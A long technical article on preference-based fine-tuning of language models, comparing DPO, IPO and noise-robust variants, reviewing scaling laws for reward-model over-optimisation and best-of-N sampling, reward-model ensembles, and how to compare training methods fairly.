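Suppose many people label the same pair of answers and a share q of them choose the same one. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the average loss is then lowest when the gap g satisfies βg = log(q/(1−q)). With β = 0.1 and 90% of the labels favouring one answer, the best gap is about 22. If all the labels favour it, there is no best gap, because every increase in g lowers the loss.

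Most preference datasets keep only one label per pair, which can't show how much people disagree. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) bases its case against DPO on this problem. If 80% of people prefer an answer, the ideal log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 is about 14. But when a pair has only one label or a few, they can easily all favour that answer, which makes DPO's target gap infinite.

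Raising β does not solve the problem, because it holds the policy closer to the reference model only when labels are divided. For a 90% preference, going from β = 0.1 to β = 1 cuts the best gap from 22 to 2.2, but for a unanimous pair the best gap is infinite at every β.

The paper illustrates this with a bandit problem, a single choice among a few fixed options. The reference model gives each of two answers 50% of the time, and people always prefer the first. DPO's best policy always gives the first answer, whatever β is. Under IPO, the paper's proposed alternative, the best policy gives the first answer 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, so β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

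They also trained small policies on three answers, with one label for each of the three pairs. One answer won both of its comparisons, and after 18,000 training steps DPO had put nearly all the probability on it at every β they tried. IPO kept the probability spread across the answers when β was large. DPO also drives the probability of an answer that never wins towards zero. Rejected answers in language-model data usually never win, since few answers appear in more than one pair.

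These policies had a separate adjustable number, or parameter, for each answer, and the researchers trained them until they stopped changing. Language models share parameters across all answers and usually make only one or a few passes through the preference pairs during training. The argument therefore shows where DPO training leads, but not how far it gets in a normal run. Stopping early limits the damage, but then β alone no longer determines the final policy. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's implicit KL limit applies only at the best policy, not on the way there. Training never reaches that policy when the labels are unanimous.

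In theory, a separate reward model has the same infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### IPO's fixed target

The Bradley-Terry score grows without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO replaces this score with the probability that people prefer an answer to a random answer from the data source. A probability can't exceed 1, so the benefit of fitting a label is limited and the KL penalty remains effective.

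In the two-answer bandit, the random competitor is the same answer half the time, which counts as a tie. The first answer therefore has a 75% chance of winning and the second a 25% chance. The ideal gap is the difference between these chances divided by β, or 1/(2β), and IPO uses this value as the target for every pair:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(g - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

When labels disagree, the best gap is smaller. With β = 0.1, the two methods compare as follows:

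| Share of labels for one answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 14 | 3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5 |

A gap of 22 means the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion since training began, and a gap of 5 means a factor of about 150. However, the same β doesn't regularise both methods equally strongly, and IPO with β = 0.01 has a target gap of 50.

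A finite target can also be too small. With β = 0.1, IPO's loss on the list-function pair is already zero at the half-trained policy, even though that policy still gives the rejected answer a far higher probability than the chosen one. This is lucky here because the chosen program contains the bug, but if the label had been correct, training would have stopped long before the policy preferred the better program.

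*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model. As with DPO, both answers can become less probable while the ratio stays at its target.

An appendix to the IPO paper contains a more extreme case. The reference model gives three answers equal probability, but the comparisons cover only two of them. If people always prefer the first answer and β is 0.1, the IPO loss is at its minimum whenever the first answer is about 148 times as probable as the second. A policy meets this condition if it gives the first answer a probability of 1.48%, the second 0.01% and the third 98.51%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy, but only if the comparisons cover every answer the reference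 model can write, which no text dataset does.

### Wrong labels are a separate problem

A model can overfit even if every label is right, because a single choice makes the preference look certain. Label noise means that some recorded choices are the reverse of what a careful labeller would choose, such as when a labeller picks the buggy program. Collecting more labels for each pair would reduce overfitting, but it would correct the wrong choices only if labellers made different mistakes.

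Two variants of DPO assume that a known share ε of the labels is flipped. Conservative DPO smooths each label by treating it as correct with probability 1 − ε:

$$L_{\text{conservative}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta g)$$

Robust DPO subtracts the second part instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta g) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

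The formulas look similar but have opposite effects on overfitting. Conservative DPO has a finite target for every pair, log((1−ε)/ε)/β, which is about 22 when ε and β are both 0.1. With robust DPO, if the flip rate really is ε, the contributions of right and wrong labels average to exactly the ordinary DPO loss on clean data, which has an infinite target.

On a single pair, robust DPO has a worse problem, which is easy to see from the losses at different gaps (with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1):

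| Gap g | DPO | IPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.524 | 0.412 |
| 22 | 0.105 | 289 | 0.325 | −0.170 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 2,025 | 0.507 | −0.618 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 9,025 | 1.000 | −1.250 |

DPO's loss approaches zero as the gap on a pair widens, and so does its gradient with respect to the gap. Robust DPO's loss has no lower bound. Once the gap is large, each further unit of βg lowers the loss by about ε/(1−2ε), which is 0.125 when ε = 0.1, so the gradient never drops below a fifth of its starting size. This applies to flipped pairs as well as correct ones. A loss that corrects for noise therefore still needs early stopping or some other limit to prevent overfitting.

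### Noise tolerance can increase overconfidence

A loss is noise-tolerant if randomly flipping some of the labels, but fewer than half, leaves its best policy unchanged. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that IPO is not noise-tolerant. For a pair with a unanimous preference, flipping a share ε of the labels moves IPO's best gap from 1/(2β) to 1/(2β) − ε/β. With β = 0.1 and 40% of labels flipped, the gap shrinks from 5 to 1. DPO and conservative DPO are not noise-tolerant either, and robust DPO is only if the flip rate it assumes exactly equals the true one. IPO's failure is fairly mild, because the gap keeps the right sign and shrinks as the evidence weakens.

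The paper's own method adds the term σ(−βg) to the DPO loss. This term is noise-tolerant because the policy that minimizes it follows the majority preference with complete certainty, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. The gap g that minimizes it is therefore infinite, which is the overconfidence that IPO was designed to prevent.

In practice, the term helps earlier in training. If a label strongly conflicts with the policy's ranking of the two answers, ordinary DPO gives the pair a large weight, even though the label may be wrong. The added term gives such pairs little weight. ROPO then drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and samples new answers to their prompts.

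Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on TL;DR data after randomly flipping some of the labels. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the dataset's chosen ones on 500 posts:

| Method | Mistral 7B, no added flips | Mistral 7B, 40% flipped | Llama 2 7B, no added flips | Llama 2 7B, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.0% | 49.6% | 56.8% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 62.0% | 45.2% | 54.2% | 51.6% |
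| Conservative DPO | 59.4% | 49.4% | 52.2% | 43.0% |
| Robust DPO | 62.4% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| ROPO | 79.0% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

IPO held up much better than DPO with Llama but slightly worse with Mistral, so the experiment doesn't settle which handles wrong labels better. ROPO was far ahead even without added flips, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original data contain many errors. But ROPO also trains on new answers from the policy, which it treats as rejected, and this could explain part of its lead.

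Extra training also did more harm when labels were wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three. Llama, trained without added flips, improved from 49.0% after one epoch to 53.6% after two.

### Recording how strong each preference is

A dataset can avoid false certainty by storing a probability for each pair instead of a single choice. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tests two ways of using such soft labels, which come from Google's PaLM 2-L model. One is conservative DPO, with each pair's own probability p in place of the fixed 1 − ε. The other, geometric DPO, shrinks the gap inside the DPO loss:

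$$L_{\text{geometric}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(2p-1)\,g\big)$$

Under geometric DPO, an evenly divided pair has no effect on training, while a pair with a 95% preference keeps most of its weight. But for any preference above 50%, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so the method sets no point at which to stop widening it.

It nevertheless produced better answers than conservative DPO, which does set one. On a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film, the geometric version beat GPT-4's plans 72.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for ordinary DPO and 35.7% for conservative DPO. Yet conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting preference labels, averaged over pairs from several sources. The paper's explanation is that a policy can closely match the stated preferences and still give the highest probability to a common but mediocre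 answer. These policies always wrote the most probable next token, so they could produce such an answer.

PaLM 2-L supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect its biases. Still, they are evidence against treating a finite gap as a goal in itself. In the same experiments, IPO beat PaLM 2-L's answers in 91.1% of comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, compared with 86.2% for DPO, but in only 56.2% on the everyday plans, compared with 83.2% for DPO.

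### Estimating which labels are wrong

Several methods from 2026 try to identify wrong labels during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as a mixture of three possibilities: the label is right, it is flipped, or the answers are too close to call. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method compares the pair's current gap with a running average. A gap well above the average counts as evidence for the label, one well below it counts as evidence of a flip, and one near it suggests a tie. The loss mixes DPO on the recorded label, DPO on the reversed label and a penalty on large gaps in either direction.

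Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. But with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, PLC-DPO lost to DPO on MT-Bench, with a win rate of 42.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 7-billion-parameter policies on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO and ROPO were almost level, at 56.75% and 56.5%.

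Qu and colleagues train a small additional network to weight each pair based on the difference and the sum of its implicit rewards. To train this network without labels known to be correct, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the policy ranks the same two answers consistently under both versions of the prompt.

The weights separated wrong labels from right ones less clearly as wrong ones became more common. On TL;DR data with 20% of labels flipped, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On Anthropic's dialogue data with 40% flipped, the network gave correct and flipped pairs nearly the same average weight (0.52 and 0.50).

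Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random, as Cho and colleagues did in some of their stress tests. Random flips are easier to detect than many real mistakes. If most labellers miss the same kind of bug, or prefer longer answers, the policy learns this pattern from the rest of the data. Its gap then matches the wrong label, and a method that relies on the gap will treat that label as correct.

Qu and colleagues' results also complicate the case for cautious losses. They trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and had GPT-5.1 compare each policy's answers with those of ordinary DPO. On TL;DR data with 20% of labels flipped, IPO won 10% of comparisons and lost about 52%, with the rest tied. Conservative DPO won 14% and lost about 36%. After one epoch of such limited training, DPO may not have changed the model enough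 to overfit. If so, a loss that restrains the policy mainly slows its improvement.

### How win rates rise and fall during training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured when models stop improving and start getting worse. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR comparisons, using three losses and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset at the end of one epoch and at four earlier points.

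The losses were DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The SLiC loss is max(0, 1 − βg), so it is zero whenever the gap g is at least 1/β. The version of IPO used also has a target gap of 1/β, twice the target in the original IPO paper.

With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The type of curve that describes over-optimisation against a separate reward model also fitted these results. With loose limits on the KL divergence, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies peaked a quarter of the way through the epoch. Each pair appears only once in an epoch, so repeated examples did not cause the decline over the rest of it.

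DPO's infinite target can't be the only cause of over-optimisation, because SLiC over-optimised about as much even though its loss doesn't reward widening a gap beyond 1/β. IPO did better, with lower KL divergences at the same β and little or no decline for the largest model. One possible reason is that IPO's squared loss penalises a gap for overshooting the target, while SLiC's loss does not.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a more general cause, which is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. In their simplest example, one labeller prefers the first of two answers and another prefers the second, so the best gap is zero, not infinite. But every policy that gives the two answers equal probability has the same DPO loss, including one that gives each of them 0.01% and a third, unseen answer 99.98%. The same cause is visible in Xu and colleagues' three-answer example.

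Another experiment used a small neural network on a toy version of text generation, with a few choices at each step and a single preference pair. The network first learned to imitate the preferred sequence. Training with each of the three losses then lowered the probability of both sequences in the pair and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it. The losses don't determine whether those unseen sequences are good or bad.

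Label accuracy was almost useless for finding the best policy. With DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit rewards ranked correctly correlated little or not at all with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rates just as badly. Tang and colleagues had similarly found that classifying stored answers well did not mean writing good ones.

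Smaller models relied more on length. Across each policy's answers to held-out prompts, length explained much more of the variation in implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger models. It also explained more when the KL limit was tight, perhaps because a policy that can change only a little learns the simplest pattern first. Penalizing length did not stop win rates from falling and may have made the fall steeper, so length was only one of the features that training exploited.

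The Pythia models date from 2023, but the same researchers report similar trends for Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model, and on Anthropic's dialogue data. Liang and colleagues also saw Mistral's win rates fall over several epochs, although they had flipped some labels on purpose. The 2026 comparisons by Cho and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues include newer models, such as Qwen2.5, but their main results compare policies after a full epoch, so those results can't show whether a policy was better a quarter of the way through.

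### When chosen answers become less probable

Some of the joint fall in the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers is a mathematical consequence of changing the policy at all, though Raheja and Pochhi call the fall likelihood displacement and list it among DPO's failures.

Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before preference training, so these answers resemble samples from the reference model. For samples from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

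$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

This average is zero if the policy hasn't changed and below zero if it has.

Suppose the reference model writes each of three programs a third of the time: `max(numbers)`, a correct but unreadable loop, and the buggy loop. Training changes these shares to 60%, 30% and 10%, so the policy writes a correct program 90% of the time instead of 67%. But the average log-probability of the reference model's programs falls by 0.24, because the large drop for the buggy loop outweighs the rise for `max(numbers)`.

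Measurements support this reading. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the probability of held-out chosen answers. The win rate rose at first and declined only after the probability had fallen a lot. In the soft-label experiments on everyday plans, DPO lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers, but the model's win rate against PaLM 2-L rose from 47.7% before preference training to 83.2% after it.

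The argument is weaker if the chosen answers don't come from the reference model. Answers it would rarely have written are not samples from it, so the formula gives no reason to expect their probability to fall. A large fall then means that the policy is moving away from answers it was supposed to learn. This may partly explain why the policy solved no problems when Xu and colleagues trained it on the CodeContests dataset's own programs.

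*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that falling probabilities do not always matter for open-ended requests, unlike in mathematics and code. There are many good ways to summarise a post, so probability that leaves one good summary may move to a better one. A hard programming problem has few correct solutions and a vast number of wrong ones, so probability that leaves a correct program will probably go to one that fails.

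### Signs a tester can monitor

A tester can catch most of these problems by measuring more than the loss and by measuring often:

| Measurement | Normal pattern | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate or pass rate on fresh answers | Rises, then levels off | Falls while the training loss still improves |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Grows along with the win rate | Keeps growing after the win rate has peaked |
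| Log-probabilities of held-out chosen and rejected answers, recorded separately | Both fall moderately | Chosen answers fall sharply, especially on code or mathematics |
| Length of fresh answers, and its correlation with implicit reward | Little change | Length explains more and more of the reward |
| Implied preference, σ(βg), on held-out pairs with many labels | Close to the share of people who chose the answer | Near 100% on pairs that divide people |

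When to measure matters as much as what to measure. Some policies peak a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so a tester who checks only at the end of each epoch can miss the best version. Saving checkpoints at 5%, 10% and 25% of the first epoch takes few resources compared with training again.

The gap between the preferred and rejected answers doesn't show whether both have become less probable, so the tester should record their log-probabilities separately. To find out which answers became more probable instead, the tester has to sample new answers and read them or, for code, run them.

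Label accuracy is still worth recording as a check for basic errors. If a script has swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the training files, accuracy on correctly labelled held-out pairs will probably drop below 50%. But a rise from 65% to 70% late in training is not a reason to continue if the win rate has started to fall.

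## How much do more preference data and more optimisation gain?

Frequent testing shows when a run starts to get worse, but a developer planning a run also wants to know in advance how far a policy can usefully move from its reference model, and whether ten times as many preference pairs would let it move much further. Answering these questions requires accurate scores at many points in many runs. Human judges are too expensive for this, so researchers use a gold reward model instead.

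### A strong model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the standard version of this experiment at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A policy generates pairs of answers, and a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen. The researchers train a weaker reward model, the proxy, on these labels. They then optimise the policy against the proxy, using PPO or best-of-N sampling. Along the way, they score the policy's answers with the gold model, but they don't use these scores in the optimisation.

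They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion. A gold score of zero is the starting policy's average, so a positive score is a gain over that policy.

With this design, researchers can easily measure the gap between the score that training raises and the score that matters. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the number of comparisons or the share of wrong labels, which would be hard with human labellers.

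The design leaves out the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. If the gold model rewards explanatory comments, it may score the buggy list function above `max(numbers)`, and the buggy program will then count as the better one. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. Their gold model also labels every pair consistently, whereas people disagree. The gold model and the proxies all belong to the GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

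### How the true score rises and falls

For PPO, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the policy has moved. The constants α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Since log 1 is zero, α is the gain at d = 1. The bracketed term is the average gain per unit of distance, and it falls by β each time d grows by a factor of about 2.7. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

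If α is 1, two slightly different values of β give these gains:

| KL divergence | Gain with β = 0.4 | Gain with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 |
| 150 | −0.03 | 3.04 |

In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, while α was nearly the same at every size. A larger reward model therefore mainly delays the decline and raises the peak.

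Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants have separate causes. A proxy's scores are noisy, so optimisation partly selects answers that scored too high by luck. This slows the gains, which is reflected in α, but ordinary noise would not make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

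Using a larger policy or adding a KL penalty did not noticeably shift the peak in gold score. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as ending the run early, stopping the policy sooner on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the PPO formula to win rates under DPO.

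### The divergence of best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling followed a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000. To place best-of-N on the same axis as PPO, they used a standard formula for its divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-N selects that answer only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which makes the answer N·u^(N−1) times as probable as under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, which gives the formula log N − (N − 1)/N.

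For N = 16 samples, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8. It grows slowly, reaching 5.9 with 1,000 samples and 10 with 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose the reference model has only two answers and gives each of them half the time. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, which doubles that answer's probability and gives a divergence of about 0.69. More samples cannot raise it further. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the samples almost never repeat. That is a reasonable assumption for long texts, but not for a short program such as `max(numbers)`, which a model may write repeatedly.

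KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either the proxy score or the gold score. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, they looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

### The return on more comparisons

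In the same study, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Four passes through the same data gave the same gold score as one, while a single pass through four times as much data did substantially better. But α and β did not follow a clean pattern as the dataset grew.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a simple rule. For M comparisons and a divergence budget K, meaning the largest KL divergence the policy may use, they prove that the average gain is at most

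$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' gold scores, and p is the chance that any given answer is a suitable reply to a new prompt. Up to constants, the gain grows as the smaller of √K and √(log M).

The theory treats training as choosing from a long list of answers whose true scores are independent draws from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about the remaining answers, so choosing among them is no better than chance. At best, the policy finds the highest-scoring of the 2pM. Very high scores are rare, so the best score rises slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 100 draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only 3.9.

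K limits the gain for a similar reason. Picking the best of N answers produces a divergence of roughly log N, so a limit of K allows a search through about e^K answers. The best of these scores about σ√(2K) above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy labels. In practice, K should grow in step with log M, because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

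Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55. In this form of the theory, 500 times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by about 40%, and doubling the data after that adds less than 3%. By the same rule, Skywork-Reward-V2's 26 million pairs would give a ceiling only 27% higher than HelpSteer3-Preference's 40,476, if the labels were equally good. These figures leave out p. If p is 1%, the full formula gives a rise of 84% instead of 40% for the same 500-fold increase.

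### Testing the rule

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They had a small Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena 140K, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the number of pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

They then tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 stored answers each. They ran best-of-N for many values of N and recorded the highest average gold score. They also reweighted the stored answers in proportion to an exponential of the proxy's score, which approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

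The table shows the share of the variation in peak gold score that each of four formulas explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. Each formula has a fitted intercept and slope.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
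| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The rule still fitted well in the noisy runs, where 33.6% of the labels were flipped relative to the exact ones. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much less decisive between √(log M) and log M. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but could not separate the formulas for the smallest one. For that smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two curves nearly coincide over the tested range and would diverge only for much larger datasets. Because the fit includes an intercept, the measured gains need not have risen by the 40% that the theory predicts.

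The preferences were simulated, and the label noise was random, unlike the biases that human labellers share. The experiment also did not train a policy, since both methods chose among answers from an unchanged model. Finally, larger datasets meant more training steps. Each step used 600 comparisons and training made one pass through the data, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. Some of the early improvement may therefore come from longer training rather than more information.

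### Spending labels on new answers

The rule treats all comparisons alike, but a label is more useful if it concerns answers the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues' formula implies a large benefit from collecting such labels, though they did not test this prediction. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for each, and α and β stay the same, the gold score rises by an extra βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and a KL divergence of 20, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 4.3.

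*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a related test that did train policies. It used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from HH-RLHF, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model supplying the preference labels. One policy learned from 77,000 stored pairs. Another started with 25,000 pairs and used the other 52,000 gold labels over three rounds, in which the gold model compared answers from the current policy with answers from the starting model. A third version used the same 77,000 stored pairs to train a proxy, which then labelled new answers in several steps.

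| Training | Gold score on HH-RLHF prompts | Gold score on UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| DPO on new answers, labelled by a proxy | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| DPO with gold labels on new answers | 2.67 | 2.46 |

With the same number of gold labels, training on new answers raised the score from 2.15 to 2.67. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, the policy with new gold labels beat ordinary DPO 42 times and lost 13 times. Its answers were somewhat longer, which may explain part of the gain. But the proxy version achieved most of the improvement without new gold labels or longer answers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on new answers in stages, even when their labels are imperfect.

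### Using several reward models

Another way to get more from a dataset is to train several reward models on it, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. If one model overrates a certain kind of answer, the others may not.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models score two versions of the list function:

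| Program | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy loop | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.28 |
| `max(numbers)` | 0.5 from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the two cautious rules prefer the correct program. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules are versions of one formula, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E averages over the ensemble and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. The first two terms of its expansion give the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the deduction for disagreement should be larger when the KL penalty is weaker.

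Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five proxies that differed only in random seed. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved best-of-N's final gold score by up to about 30% with exact labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even at 12,500 samples, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

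PPO still over-optimised against the cautious ensembles until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing this took a penalty of 0.2, and that larger penalty considerably reduced the gains. Ensembles improved results further when combined with larger proxy reward models and more data.

Tests on human-labelled data were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and built reward models from each. They then used best-of-N to choose TL;DR summaries. Summaries chosen by an ensemble drawn from all five pretrained models beat the SFT model's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference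 data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

PPO also exploited flaws shared by every reward model in the ensemble. With an ensemble trained on helpfulness data, the share of answers in a particular list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree about it, and here they all rewarded the same features.

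The other obstacle is the computation that ensembles require. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes them as too computationally demanding for training large models online and proposes a single reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. A less demanding kind of ensemble shares one language model and adds several small output layers. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model that had three such layers reached gold scores similar to those from PPO with three separate reward models.

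*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that no method is consistently best. Model size and the starting model mattered most, and methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The comparison measures accuracy and calibration on stored preference pairs but doesn't train any policies, so it does not show which method best prevents over-optimisation.

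## How should two training methods be compared fairly?

In Xu and colleagues' experiments on code, the choice of settings changed PPO's score by more than twice the final gap between PPO and DPO. A gap between two methods' scores can therefore easily reflect how carefully each was tuned rather than which method is better.

### What to hold fixed and what to tune

Both methods should start from the same checkpoint, train on the same preference pairs, and be evaluated with the same prompts, judge, length limit and sampling temperature. Keeping the data the same takes some care when one method generates new answers during training. Tang and colleagues used the stored pairs to train the preference model that guided their online runs, so those runs used no extra human labels.

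Two methods trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computing time, because online methods also have to generate and score answers. If researchers can't equalise the computing time, they should at least report the GPU-hours for each method, including any used for a reward model.

The learning rate, number of passes through the data and β should be tuned separately for each method. For example, the same β gives DPO and IPO different targets, so sharing one value would favour whichever method it suits better.

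Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, criticise the common practice of comparing a new method's best run with a baseline at its default settings. They tuned DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides each implicit reward by the answer's length. They trained the policies on SafeRLHF preference pairs and used an existing reward model to score the policies' answers to HH-RLHF prompts.

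At their best settings, the three methods were nearly level. DPO beat SimPO in 47.5% of direct comparisons and lost 51.1%. When each method used settings at the 75th percentile of its own runs, DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%, and many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model. The search covered 24 combinations of SimPO's own two settings but only five values of β for DPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a lucky best run but doesn't explain why typical DPO runs did worse.

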